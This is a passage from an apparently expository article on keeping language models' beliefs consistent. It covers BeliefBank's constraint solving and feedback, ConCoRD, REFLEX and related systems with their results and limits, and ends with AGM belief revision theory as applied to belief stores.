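The value of λ matters most at the extremes. If λ were 4, dropping "vertebrate" would carry a penalty of 2.4, more than the 2.0 for changing nothing, so the solver would leave the contradiction in place. If λ were 0, the model's confidence would have no effect, and four options would tie with a penalty of zero, including the one in which a pine is a vertebrate and neither a tree nor a plant. BeliefBank used the same λ for every sentence, so the balance between the rules and the model's confidence was fixed.

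### Feeding stored beliefs back to the model

The solver works only on answers the model has already given, so repairing the store doesn't change how the model answers the next question. Only feedback can affect a new answer. The system selects three stored beliefs and puts them in the context before the question. Kassner and colleagues' model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, but answered "no" when they put "Swallows are not fish" before the same question.

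They tried two ways of choosing the beliefs. On-topic feedback takes three at random from those about the same animal or plant. Relevant feedback uses the constraints to find the beliefs with the most at stake:

1. The system supposes that the model will answer "yes" and finds the stored beliefs that would clash with that answer.
2. It does the same for "no".
3. It takes the three strongest clashes from both lists. If it finds no relevant belief, it uses a random one about the same animal or plant instead.

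If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal" are good candidates for the context, because answering "no" would clash strongly with both. Kassner and colleagues used three beliefs per context because that number worked best when they tried it.

The sentences enter the context without their weights, so the model cannot distinguish a belief held at 0.55 from one held at 0.99, and either may be false. Kassner and colleagues suggest training models to respond to different levels of confidence, but leave that to later work.

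### The design of the 2021 experiment

The frozen model was the T5-large version of Macaw, trained on about 400,000 questions with answers. Kassner reports that it had 770 million weights, a modest size even then. The model answered each question "yes" or "no" and gave a confidence score.

The rules came mostly from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts stored as triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). Kassner and colleagues picked 121 general concepts, avoiding ambiguous words such as "bat", and turned hand-checked facts about these concepts into 1,836 implications. For the exclusions, they used the category trees in ConceptNet and WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and assumed that categories directly under the same heading never overlap. This added 388 pairs of rules, for a total of 2,612 constraints.

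They also wrote weaker rules that run backwards. From "dogs have tails" and similar facts, they made a rule that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat, or another of the listed animals with tails. They intended these rules to discourage the solver from labelling everything false, but a system that rejects every sentence also satisfies them. The rules instead penalise the solver for accepting that something has a tail while rejecting every listed animal it could be.

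The rule weights were much cruder than the 0.8 in the example about tails, because all the forward rules and exclusions shared one weight and all the backward rules shared another. "Dogs have tails", which has exceptions, counted as much as "dogs are mammals". The team chose the two weights that gave the most accurate store on a separate set of 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants, and they also fitted λ on separate data. Nobody trained the model for the task, but fitting the system around it took some labelled data.

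The main test used 12,525 sentences about 85 other animals and plants. The system received the questions in ten equal batches, and after each batch Kassner and colleagues scored everything in the store so far. When they used the solver on its own, it started again each time from all the raw answers to date, so a label it had changed after one batch could change back after a later one.

They measured accuracy with a figure called F1, because far more of the sentences were false than true and a system could do well on a plain percentage by always answering "no". F1 combines precision, the share of sentences labelled true that really are true, with recall, the share of true sentences that the system labels true:

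F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macaw's recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, giving an F1 of about 70%. It labelled nearly every true sentence as true, but almost half the sentences it labelled as true were false, including "A poodle is a bathroom".

### Results

The scores below are percentages. "Raw" means that the store simply kept the model's answers.

| Configuration | F1 after batch 1 | F1 after batch 5 | F1 after batch 10 | Consistency after batch 10 |
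|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| On-topic feedback | 69.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Constraint solving | 72.3 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and constraint solving | 72.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver's contribution to accuracy grew from about 3 points after the first batch to 16.5 after the last. After the first batch, the store held only a tenth of the sentences, so many rules had a stored condition but no stored conclusion, or the reverse. As more sentences about each animal were added, more rules applied, and a false answer conflicted with more of the other answers. Feedback had no effect in the first batch because the store was empty. On-topic feedback raised F1 above the raw score by about 4 points after the second batch, nearly 8 after the fifth and 8.5 after the tenth. When the solver was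 also running, on-topic feedback added less than a point to the final accuracy.

A user of such a system would have seen less improvement than the final column suggests. The scores describe the store after repair, so a wrong answer from the first batch counts as correct if the solver has since changed its label, even though the user would already have received the wrong answer.

Kassner and colleagues also tried giving feedback all at once. They took the model's raw answers to every question, then asked every question again with the most relevant of those answers in the context. This raised F1 from 69.3 to 74.5, well below the 79.5 from building up the store batch by batch, even though each question could draw on the whole store. They attribute the gap to the quality of the feedback, since the gradual version feeds back answers that earlier feedback has already improved, while the one-off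 version feeds back the model's original mistakes. If they are right, giving feedback in stages matters more than having more answers in the store.

In a brief trial of human correction, a person fixed all the wrong beliefs in the store after the first batch, six on average (presumably for each animal or plant), and the experiment then continued with the solver as before. Final F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the improvement from the corrected entries themselves. This extra gain must have come from the corrections' effect on other sentences. If a person restores "a poodle is a dog", for example, the exclusion rules count against every later answer that makes it a bird or a fish. Kassner and colleagues call the result preliminary, and 2 points from one short trial is weak evidence, but it shows how someone could correct such a system without changing the model.

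### Why feedback helped at all

It is surprising that the feedback improved the model's answers, because every belief in it came from the model itself. Kassner and colleagues offered two speculative explanations. Feedback such as "a swallow is not a fish" may direct the model's processing to the relevant facts. It may also clarify an ambiguous word. For example, "a swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird.

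An earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), which its authors later marked obsolete, suggests a less flattering explanation. Most of the stored beliefs are negative, so a few sentences containing "not" may simply make the model more likely to answer "no", which helps because its usual mistake is a false "yes".

A check in the final paper is evidence against this as the main explanation. Kassner and colleagues fed back random beliefs about other animals and plants, which presumably contained just as many negations. F1 ended at about 72%, which they did not consider significantly different from no feedback. Random beliefs about the right animal or plant raised it to 77.8%, so most of the benefit depended on which animal or plant the beliefs were about. Negations might still have a stronger effect when they concern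 the animal in question.

### Repairs that went wrong

The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". The model had also accepted that rats catch mice and have tails, and several backward rules linked those properties to being a cat. Each rule had little weight, but their combined weight was enough to change the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the model rejects "a rat is a cat" with a confidence of 0.9. It also rejects "a rat is a feline", and a rule of weight 1 makes every cat a feline. If λ is 1, the penalty for calling the rat a cat is at most 1.9, which is the sum of 0.9 for overruling the model and 1 for violating the rule about felines. Suppose there are also backward rules, each of weight 0.3, that a rat can satisfy only by being a cat. Violating six of them carries a penalty of 1.8, so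 the solver keeps the right answer. A seventh raises the penalty to 2.1, and the solver concludes that a rat is a cat.

Raising the weight of the rule about felines would fix the rat example, but the solver would still add up the weak rules as if each were independent evidence. Having fur, having a tail and catching mice tend to go together, so the second and third features add less evidence than the first. A solver that only sums penalties cannot account for this overlap, so it gives too much influence to any subject on which the rule-writers happened to write many rules.

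Feedback can also spread errors. When asked without context, the model correctly answered that a poodle is a dog. But it had earlier answered that a poodle is not a mammal, and when the system supplied that answer as context, the model denied that a poodle is a dog. If the new answer is stored, it can cause more errors when supplied as context for later questions. The results therefore depend on the order of the questions, and a mistake does more damage if it comes early. The solver may repair such an error, but only if enough correct answers about poodles remain to outweigh it.

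### How independent the scores were

The 96% consistency score shows little more than that the solver worked, because Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by counting violations of the same constraints the solver was trying to satisfy. The remaining 4% consists largely of cases where satisfying a rule would have carried a larger penalty than breaking it, and a smaller λ would have reduced that share. The 81% score from relevant feedback without the solver is more informative, because there the model itself gave the more consistent answers. But even then the system used the constraints to decide which reminders to supply.

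The accuracy score isn't fully independent of the constraints either. To save time, the team hand-labelled only those of the 12,525 sentences that no other sentence implied, and used the constraints to infer the rest. If a person marks "a poodle is a dog" as true, the constraints label "a poodle has a tail" true and "a poodle is a bird" false. A system that also marks "a poodle is a dog" as true and obeys the constraints will agree with those labels, even if its model contains no other information about poodles. The labels can also be wrong when a constraint has exceptions. A constraint that birds can fly, for example, would label "a penguin can fly" true, and a system would score higher for agreeing. Kassner and colleagues call the labels "silver" rather than "gold" for this reason.

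*BaRDa* (2023), a later dataset, avoids some of this circularity. It labels each statement as true or false in the real world and separately labels each inference as valid or invalid. It scores factual accuracy, reasoning and consistency separately, and the consistency score requires no truth labels. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, names two later systems that use BeliefBank's approach, so the same caution applies to their results.

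The gain in accuracy is still informative, because a set of labels can satisfy every rule and be wrong. In the pine example, four of the eight options satisfied every rule, but only one was right. The solver had no access to the hand-made labels for the 85 animals and plants. It had to use the model's answers to choose among consistent sets of labels, and it could have made the store less accurate, for example by labelling a poodle as a bird and changing its other labels to match. Since F1 rose by 16.5 points, the true answers must usually have outweighed the false ones when they conflicted.

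*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) tested the same version of Macaw on BeliefBank's data. F1 was 52% on sentences that serve as conditions in the rules and 90% on those that serve as conclusions. If Kassner and colleagues' run had a similar imbalance, the solver could have used fairly reliable answers about what follows from being a bird to correct unreliable answers about what is a bird.

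The clearest evidence comes from on-topic feedback, which used no constraints. It raised F1 by 8.5 points while consistency stayed at about 72%, so the gain can't have come from satisfying the constraints better.

Much of the gain may have come from correcting a simple bias. Macaw said "yes" too often, and the exclusion rules mostly turn a "yes" into a "no". If recall had stayed at 98%, an F1 of 85.8 would mean that precision had risen from 54% to about 76%. A system could also reduce false "yes" answers without rules, by recording a sentence as true only if the model's confidence exceeded a higher threshold. Kassner and colleagues report no such comparison, so we don't know how much of the 16.5 points required reasoning about contradictions.

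### The same model with differently worded questions

BeliefBank's definition of belief includes giving the same answer to different phrasings of a question. Its experiment didn't test this, but an independent team's results suggest that the raw model would have done badly. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) used the same version of Macaw and nearly the same facts, with questions of the form "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" Without a store or a solver, the model scored 83.1% on F1 and 83.5% on consistency, compared with 69.3% and 72.5% in the original experiment.

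The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the wording is the most obvious explanation. If the wording was responsible, rewording the questions improved accuracy by nearly 14 points, almost as much as the solver did.

Mitchell and colleagues then ran a similar solver with BeliefBank's own constraints. F1 rose only from 83.1% to 86.2%, and consistency from 83.5% to 93.4%. (They did better with rules that a second model inferred.) The 86.2% is close to the 85.8% that Kassner and colleagues reached from a much lower starting point. The simplest explanation is that good questions and constraint solving fix many of the same mistakes, so using both improves results by less than the sum of their separate gains.

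A larger version of Macaw, with 3 billion weights, had a higher raw F1 of 85.5%, but the same constraints still raised it by 5 points, to 90.5%. A better model therefore doesn't necessarily gain less from the solver, at least at these sizes.

All these models predate the large chatbots, so the 2021 scores don't describe current systems. Kassner writes in her thesis that the obvious failures of early models have given way to subtler inconsistencies, and that her group had to move to harder tests when it went from a model with 770 million weights to one with 11 billion. A solver can repair a contradiction only if a rule exposes it, and a list of 2,612 rules about animals and plants would miss most of the subtler ones.

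## Where the rules that link beliefs come from

People had to check BeliefBank's rules by hand, and the rules covered only animals and plants. A belief store for general use would need rules about every subject it covers, and nobody could write them all in advance. Researchers have since obtained rules from a second model that compares pairs of sentences, and from the language model itself, which can generate reasons for its answers.

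### Rules written by people

Hand-written rules are useful mainly because they add information the model lacks. For example, Kassner and colleagues used a rule that plants are not vertebrates to correct Macaw about the pine. But such rules depend on wording. The condition "X is a dog" matches "a poodle is a dog" but not "poodles are a breed of dog". This didn't matter in BeliefBank, because the team made the test sentences by filling in X in the rules. A system that stored sentences from ordinary conversation would have to interpret the wording of each new sentence to work out which rules apply.

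### Rules inferred by a second model

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train models for it on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. The usual definition of entailment in this task, quoted in *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), is looser than the one in logic because it requires only that a person would typically make the inference.

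Mitchell and colleagues used such a model to replace BeliefBank's hand-written rules. Their system, ConCoRD, takes a batch of questions and works as follows:

1. A frozen question-answering model proposes one or more answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small model turns each question and answer into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".
3. The inference model compares the statements in pairs and gives a relation and a confidence for each pair. The system discards relations below a confidence threshold.
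4. A weighted MaxSAT solver chooses one answer to each question, balancing the first model's probabilities against the relations.

The solver searches for the combination with the highest score. Each chosen answer with probability *p* multiplies the score by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each violated relation with confidence *r* multiplies it by 1 − *r*. A tuned setting controls how much the answers count relative to the relations.

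In an example from the paper, the model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. To use invented numbers, suppose Tbilisi has a probability of 0.8 for Georgia and 0.6 for Afghanistan, with Kabul at 0.4, and the inference model is 90% confident that the two Tbilisi statements contradict each other. Keeping Tbilisi for both scores 4 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.6. Switching Afghanistan to Kabul scores 4 × 0.67 = 2.7, so the solver switches. Logic alone doesn't rule out one city being the capital of two countries. The inference model has learned that people would take the statements to conflict, so nobody had to write a rule about capitals.

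On the BeliefBank questions, the inferred rules raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1% to 91.4%, about 5 points higher than with BeliefBank's own hand-written rules. Consistency reached 92.0%, slightly lower than with the hand-written rules, which is unsurprising because the score counts violations of those rules. With the 3-billion-weight Macaw, the inferred rules raised F1 to 93.1% and consistency from 87.1% to 94.7%.

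Surprisingly, guessed rules worked better than checked ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones works better than sticking to a fixed list. The inference model may also have contributed its own knowledge. If it judges that "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow has feathers", it has supplied a fact about birds as well as a link between two answers. Some of the 8-point gain might therefore come from consulting a second model, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of coherence.

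ConCoRD also had to correct for the fact that the solver can satisfy an entailment rule by rejecting its premise. If "a sparrow is a bird" entails twenty other sentences and the model wrongly rejected three of them, rejecting that premise removes all three violations, even though the model accepted the other seventeen sentences. Mitchell and colleagues added a bonus for cases where the premise and the sentence it entails are both true, which improved the results.

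The method's results depend on the choice of inference model. With the larger Macaw, F1 ranged from 89.2% to 93.1% across three inference models, and the best one for animals and plants wasn't the best for other questions. In a test with harder, open-ended questions, where the system compared candidate answers with a sentence from a reference text, the gain was less than 2 points.

A deeper limitation is that ConCoRD compares only two statements at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that involves three, like the one about the gas plants produce. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) sketches a remedy in which every related group of three statements is also rated, then every group of four, and so on, but it describes the resulting problem as not yet suitable for practical MaxSAT solvers.

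### Reasons from the model itself

When a model is asked why its answer is true, its reply supplies new sentences and a link from them to the answer. Researchers have added checks because the reply may be wrong, or the model may contradict it when asked about it directly.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that asks a model for reasons both for and against a statement. Given "War cannot have a tie", the system prompts the model to continue "True, because" and also "False, because". One reason the model gave was that in war there is always a victor and a loser. The system then checks whether the model accepts this reason and rejects its negation. If the model fails the check, the system asks for reasons for and against that reason, down to a depth of two, and removes branches that never reach a statement that passes the check. A solver then labels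 the remaining statements, including the original.

With a frozen GPT-3, this method answered 85.2% of the questions correctly on CREAK, a test of factual claims. Asking GPT-3 directly scored 60.3%, and the best rival prompting method scored 75.4%. In these experiments GPT-3 produced the statements, but a separate inference model supplied the logical relations between them.

Entailer, built by Tafjord and colleagues, has its model judge the links as well. The model has 11 billion weights and is trained to produce premises for a conclusion, judge whether a statement is true, and judge whether premises entail a conclusion. The score of a one-step proof is the product of the scores for its premises and its inference. Entailer's direct judgement of whether a suit of armour conducts electricity was uncertain, but it gave high scores to the premises that armour is made of metal and that metals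 conduct electricity. If the premises scored 0.98 and 0.97 and the inference 0.95, the proof would score about 0.90, which would replace a lower direct score.

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, choosing answers by their Entailer proofs was about as accurate as answering directly. Both methods scored 75.2% on the first set, and on the second the proofs scored 75.4% against 74.1% for direct answers. The benefit was in the explanations, since people judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. But Entailer picks the best proof for each answer separately, so it can confirm contradictory statements without detecting the contradiction.

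### REFLEX and the belief graph

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) added negations and a solver to Entailer. For each question, their system, REFLEX, builds a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules connecting them. Their opening example asks whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When they queried the frozen model about each option separately, it accepted both and was more confident about the spider.

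REFLEX builds the graph in five steps:

1. It turns each option into a statement: "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. It works backwards from each statement to possible reasons, which is called backward chaining. The model's reasons for the giraffe are "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". For the spider they are "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent". REFLEX then asks for reasons for these reasons, down to a depth of five.
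3. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each set of premises implies its conclusion, and records the confidence of each answer. This step is self-querying. It matters because a model can offer a premise that it then rejects.
4. It writes the negation of each statement, such as "spiders do not give live birth", looks for reasons for that too, and adds a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true.
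5. It adds a rule that at least one option must be true, which the solver may never break, and penalties for accepting more than one.

The graph for one question has hundreds of statements (the paper gives an average of more than 350 in one place and about 600 in another). The solver then looks for the labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = (penalties for statements whose labels change) + (penalties for violated rules)

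This resembles the objective in BeliefBank, but each generated rule has its own penalty, based on how confidently the model endorsed it. Raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so REFLEX spreads them out. A confidence *c* becomes a penalty of e^(9(*c* − 1)) for a statement and 1.02 × e^(36(*c* − 1)) for a generated rule. Breaking a rule that the model endorsed at 0.99 adds a penalty of 0.71, but at 0.9 the penalty is only 0.03. The penalty is 1.1 for violating a negation pair and 0.98 for accepting two options. The graph gives each set of labels a probability proportional to e^(−total penalty), so the set with the lowest total penalty is the most probable.

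Suppose the model accepts "spiders give live birth" with confidence 0.98, "giraffes give live birth" with 0.97 and "spiders do not give live birth" with 0.6. It also accepts both premises about mammals, and accepts the rule linking them to giraffes with confidence 0.99. It rejects "a spider is a rodent", so the reasons given for spiders giving live birth don't support that claim. These confidences are invented, but the penalties follow from REFLEX's formulas. The example leaves out the other negations and a factor that weakens rules at the edge of the graph.

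| Option | Cost of changed labels | Cost of violated rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Drop "spiders give live birth" | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Drop "spiders do not give live birth" | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Drop "giraffes give live birth" | 0.76 | 1.81 | 2.57 |
| Drop "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders do not give live birth" | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The solver drops the spider and answers "giraffe". The model's answers favoured the spider, but the rule about mammals, which came from the model's own reason for the giraffe, reversed the result. Without that rule, the last option would have a penalty of only 0.79 and the solver would choose the spider.

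REFLEX ignores a negation pair if the model's scores for the statement and its negation are within 0.3 of each other, on the grounds that the model is too uncertain. Taken literally, this rule also excludes pairs where the model accepts both with near certainty, which are the most blatant contradictions.

### Why consistency rose and accuracy did not

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of 339, 500 and 784 multiple-choice questions that require some reasoning. They used Entailer's model with its weights frozen. The scores are percentages.

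| Dataset | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The changes in accuracy amount to about two questions on EntailmentBank, five on OBQA and two on QuaRTz. The consistency scores measure agreement with rules that the model itself produced. The negation pairs contributed most to consistency. On a separate set of EntailmentBank questions, consistency was 96.1% with all the rules, 93.8% without the generated reasons and 90.4% without the negation pairs.

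Most repairs are unlikely to change an answer. The consistency score covers hundreds of statements per question, while accuracy depends only on which of a few options ranks highest. If the solver corrects a contradiction between "rodents are mammals" and its negation, consistency rises whether or not the answer changes. The model alone also gets some help in the comparison, because Kassner and colleagues took its most confident option as its answer. This resolves the contradiction of accepting two options, though not always correctly.

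A repair that changes an answer can make it worse. In one case, the model believed that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. It correctly denied that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. These beliefs conflict, and the solver kept the two false ones and overturned the true one. Every sentence and every generated rule in REFLEX comes from the same model, so if the model is wrong about a subject, its reasons are likely to be wrong too. BeliefBank's rules, and probably ConCoRD's, added knowledge from outside the model, which may be why those systems improved accuracy by much more. Different questions and a different baseline could also explain some of the gap.

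Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of the EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. The share of errors due to each cause is approximate, and an error could have more than one cause.

- In about 30%, the graph lacked a rule it needed. Asked whether a human cannot survive the loss of the liver, a lung or a kidney, REFLEX chose the lung, because it never produced the rule that someone with two lungs can live without one.
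- In another 30% or so, the model held false beliefs too strongly for the solver to correct, as with the river deltas.
- Bad rules accounted for about 10%. The model reasoned that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and therefore that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.
- Ambiguous statements caused about 10%. REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers as a source that "could always provide freshwater" because glaciers won't always exist.
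- About 10% had several defensible answers. You can fill a beach ball with water, but the expected answer was oxygen.

A better solver would help with few of these errors. The solver had already found the labels with the lowest total penalty for the graph it received, but the model had left out some rules and supplied some false beliefs.

REFLEX builds a new graph for each question and keeps nothing for the next one, so it isn't a belief store. It could decide that spiders don't give live birth, then accept that they do in the next question. It also loses the record of which premises supported its decision. Kassner and colleagues list a persistent graph across questions as future work. Building a graph is also slow, taking about ten seconds with full parallel processing and several minutes without it. The delay comes from calls to the model, which take about two seconds each, while the solver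 takes less than a millisecond.

### Newer models with a solver

These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) connected solvers to eight newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained it to reason at length before answering. Each test gave the model a set of premises, such as a meeting schedule and the capacity of the rooms, and about five related questions. For each question, the model had to say whether the premises entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it open.

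The rules in this experiment came from the premises, and the model translated its answers into formal logic. After each answer, the solver checked whether everything so far could be true together. If not, the solver identified a group of clashing answers and the system asked the model to revise, changing earlier answers only as a last resort. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with no contradiction rose from 56% to 94%. With the four other models in the main test, it rose from 46–55% to 88–92%.

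Accuracy changed much less here too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% when it answered directly, 84% when asked to write out its reasoning, and 85% with the solver. A system could avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" to everything, but Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed. In a manual check, about 93% of the translations into logic were correct.

This is good evidence that solvers still help models from around 2025 avoid contradicting themselves on a handful of questions. It is weaker evidence about a belief store, because the premises were all in the prompt and the researchers wrote them so that they could be expressed in logic. A store also accumulates sentences on many subjects, so someone or something has to decide which ones to compare.

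### Checking a large store

A store of *n* sentences contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 sentences would require 49,995,000 comparisons. At a hundredth of a second each, checking them one after another would take nearly six days. Entailment runs in one direction, so looking for it as well would mean testing each pair both ways, which doubles the work. Checking every group of three, as the oxygen example requires, would mean about 167 billion comparisons.

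Adding one sentence to an already checked store of 10,000 needs only 10,000 new comparisons, but most would be pointless, such as comparing a sentence about poodles with one about tax law. Systems therefore search for a few related sentences and compare only those. *MELD* (2026), which describes a way to merge different agents' memories, reports that searching takes about 3.8 milliseconds per 1,000 stored claims, or 38 milliseconds for 10,000. An inference model then checks the pairs found by the search. In a small test with 48 pairs, it flagged all 8 contradictions, but it also flagged about 13 pairs that were not contradictions, so only 38% of the flagged pairs were real ones. A solver that used those 13 false contradictions would try to repair beliefs that had nothing wrong with them.

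The largest test of this approach used Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a fact, searches for passages that might contradict it, judges them, and uses what it finds to search again. Of 700 randomly chosen facts, the system flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The figure is a lower bound because the system cannot flag a contradiction it never retrieves.

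On a harder set, in which people had labelled about a third of the facts as inconsistent, the system scored an inconsistent fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of its false alarms came from missing context. It confused people with the same name, compared facts from different years, and treated "Alice believes Earth is flat" as contradicting "Bob believes Earth is round". Short sentences in a belief store often leave out the date and the speaker, which would make the same mistakes likely.

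Newer models may notice contradictions without a separate inference model, at least in a short prompt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places and invited them to point out the problem. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. A model like o4-mini could probably check a small set of retrieved beliefs well, but it can't compare a retrieved belief with one the search missed. In its measure of success, *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) likewise counts a group of agents as preserving a conflict only if both conflicting facts are present.

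Similarity is also a poor guide to which sentences conflict. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test for systems that work through long collections of text, includes 700 memos with 2,500 statements, and 15 of the memos contain a conflicting claim. In one example, a memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another schedules her for 9 a.m. on Monday, and a third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for 2 p.m. on Friday. A search for statements about Ms Lee could miss the third memo, which doesn't mention her. *LongHarness Bench* recommends reading everything once, arranging the statements in a table or graph of relationships, and deriving new facts from pairs of entries. A belief store could build such a graph as sentences arrive, but it would again need rules for which relationships matter and which exclude each other.

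## Taking in new evidence

BeliefBank stored only answers from its own model. A belief store in everyday use would also receive statements from users, documents and tools, some of which would conflict with its entries. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes an agent memory that compares each new statement with what it already holds on the same point and puts the pair into one of seven classes. Suppose the store contains "Ana works in the Lisbon office". The following invented statements illustrate the classes.

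| New statement | Class |
|---|---|
| "Ana's desk in Lisbon is by the window" | Consistent |
| "Ana works at our Lisbon office" | Duplicate |
| "Ana has transferred to Porto" | Update |
| "Ana has never worked in Lisbon" | Explicit conflict |
| "The Lisbon office closed in May" | Implicit invalidation |
| "Ana is working from Porto this week" | Temporary exception |
| "Ana may have moved, I'm not sure" | Uncertain |

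An update means the old entry was true until recently, while a conflict means it may never have been true. In both cases the memory changes the old entry's status but keeps the entry and its source. A system that treated an employee's week in Porto as a job transfer would wrongly mark a true belief about where they work as outdated.

### The AGM postulates

The best-known theory of how beliefs should change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes the theory's three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence without adding its negation. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it.

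In an example adapted from a textbook, you believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, so you conclude that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then you learn that it is in Brazil. Simply adding this fact would make your beliefs contradict each other, so you must revise them by giving up at least one of the three you started with.

AGM doesn't say which one. It sets out conditions, called postulates, that any rational method of revision should meet. There are six basic ones:

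1. Closure: the revised set contains everything that follows logically from it.
2. Success: the revised set contains the new sentence.
3. Inclusion: the revised set contains nothing except what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together.
4. Vacuity: if the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, all of them stay.
5. Consistency: the revised set is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
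6. Extensionality: two logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revised set.

Two supplementary postulates require, roughly, that revising by "A and B" give the same result as revising by A and then adding B, as long as B doesn't conflict with the result of revising by A.

*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes the postulates as an attempt to capture minimal change. If you learn that Pedro was born in June, you should keep all your beliefs about his birthplace and not start believing that he likes football. But minimal change often leaves a choice. You could accept that Massaguassú is in Brazil by giving up either the belief that the men are compatriots or the belief that Pedro was born there. AGM therefore assumes that some beliefs are harder to give up than others, an ordering called epistemic entrenchment.

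Almeida and Casals point out that the theory offers little guidance on obtaining this ordering. In BeliefBank, the model's confidence scores and the rule weights play a similar role. Almeida and Casals also note that exact revision is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of beliefs.

AGM also assumes a static world. *Updates in Answer Set Programming* reports Katsuno and Mendelzon's argument that the postulates suit new information about such a world but not news that the world has changed. Suppose you believe that exactly one of two doors is unlocked. If someone finds the front door unlocked, you should conclude that the back door is locked. If someone instead makes sure the front door is unlocked, turning the key only if it was locked, you learn nothing about the back door. In both cases the new sentence is "the front door is unlocked", so a store that records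 only that sentence loses the difference between them.

### A store as a belief base

The belief sets in the original AGM theory are logically closed, so they are infinite. A set that contains "oxygen is colourless" must also contain "oxygen is colourless or Paris is in Spain", and endless other sentences of this kind. A computer can't list them all, but it can store a finite number of sentences and work out consequences when it needs them. Philosophers call such a finite set a belief base, and Sven Ove Hansson developed versions of the AGM postulates for belief bases.

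How a belief store divides text into entries can affect what a system still believes after a correction, even when the division doesn't change what the entries imply together. Suppose one store has separate entries for "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle has a tail", and another has the single entry "a poodle is a dog with a tail". If a reliable source reports that poodles have no tails, the system can remove the tail entry from the first store and keep the other. With the second store, it must either rewrite the entry or lose the belief that poodles are dogs.

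The store may also hold only part of what the system believes. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an agent's beliefs may be spread over its memory, retrieved text, summaries and weights, which makes AGM harder to apply. Revising an entry in the store doesn't change the knowledge in the model's weights.

### Refusing a new statement

The most questionable postulate for a belief store is Success, which requires it to accept every new sentence. A store that obeyed it would give up "oxygen is colourless" as soon as a student reported a green gas, and return to it as soon as another student disagreed. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* concedes that the policy of always preferring the new sentence is "obviously not the right one in every situation", but explains that AGM assumes the agent has a good reason for the preference. The theory therefore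 applies after the agent has decided to believe what it was told. A belief store needs a way to make that decision, because web pages, users and its own model may all be wrong.

Philosophers have developed non-prioritised forms of belief revision, which let an agent reject new information. In one version, the agent revises its beliefs in the usual way if the new sentence is credible, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. In another, the agent adds the new sentence and then removes contradictions without giving that sentence special protection, so it may be removed.

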